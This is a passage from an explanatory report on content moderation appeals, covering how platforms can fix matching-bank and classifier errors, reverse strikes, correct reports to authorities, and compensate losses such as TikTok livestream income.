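Restoring one item doesn't fix the error that caused its removal. If the 1,000 wrongful removals in the invented example all came from one mistaken entry in a matching bank, a single successful appeal would give the platform enough information to delete the entry and restore every copy, including those of the 900 users who never appealed. This doesn't happen automatically, as the 210 successful appeals over the Colombian police cartoon showed.

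Classifier mistakes are harder to correct at the source because no single entry causes them. Engineers can raise the threshold or retrain the model, but they would then have to rescore old removals and restore the posts that no longer qualify for removal. Doing this for every successful appeal would be wasteful. A platform could instead watch for groups of similar posts with many successful appeals, and have people check a sample of the uncontested removals in each group. This is probably the best available way to reach users who don't appeal.

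Platforms also need to reverse strikes and other penalties. In a Romanian case from 2025, Appeals Centre Europe found that a TikTok post had not broken the hate speech rule and recommended that TikTok restore it and delete the strike. TikTok reported that it had done both. A platform that restores a post but keeps the strike leaves the user closer to losing the account. If the platform has already closed the account because of that strike, it also needs to reopen the account.

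Reports to authorities are much harder to undo. A platform can delete its own strike, but once it has sent a report about suspected child abuse, other organizations hold copies. The platform could send them a correction and tell the user, who may not know whether a report exists. Being cleared by the police doesn't necessarily get the account reopened, as the San Francisco father found.

Platforms don't normally pay for earnings lost during a wrongful ban. YouTube comes closest by holding advertising income during a Content ID dispute. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for losses caused when a platform breaches the Act. But a platform can make an honest mistake, explain it properly and correct it after a complaint without breaching the Act. The dress-shop owner in Eindhoven would then need another legal basis, such as breach of contract, to recover her lost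 sales.

Live broadcasts are the clearest example of harm that remains after a successful appeal. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* reports that in the last quarter of 2025 TikTok acted against 17.7 million live sessions worldwide for breaking its rules on earning money, and restored 3.75 million. The actions included warnings and loss of income, so many of these broadcasts may have stayed on air. Some of the restored sessions may also date from before that quarter.

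TikTok can restore a livestream's eligibility to earn money after the broadcast, but it can't recover the gifts viewers would have sent while it was live. A performer with a regular show could estimate the loss from other weeks, but a protest group that couldn't broadcast its march has no regular broadcast to use for comparison.
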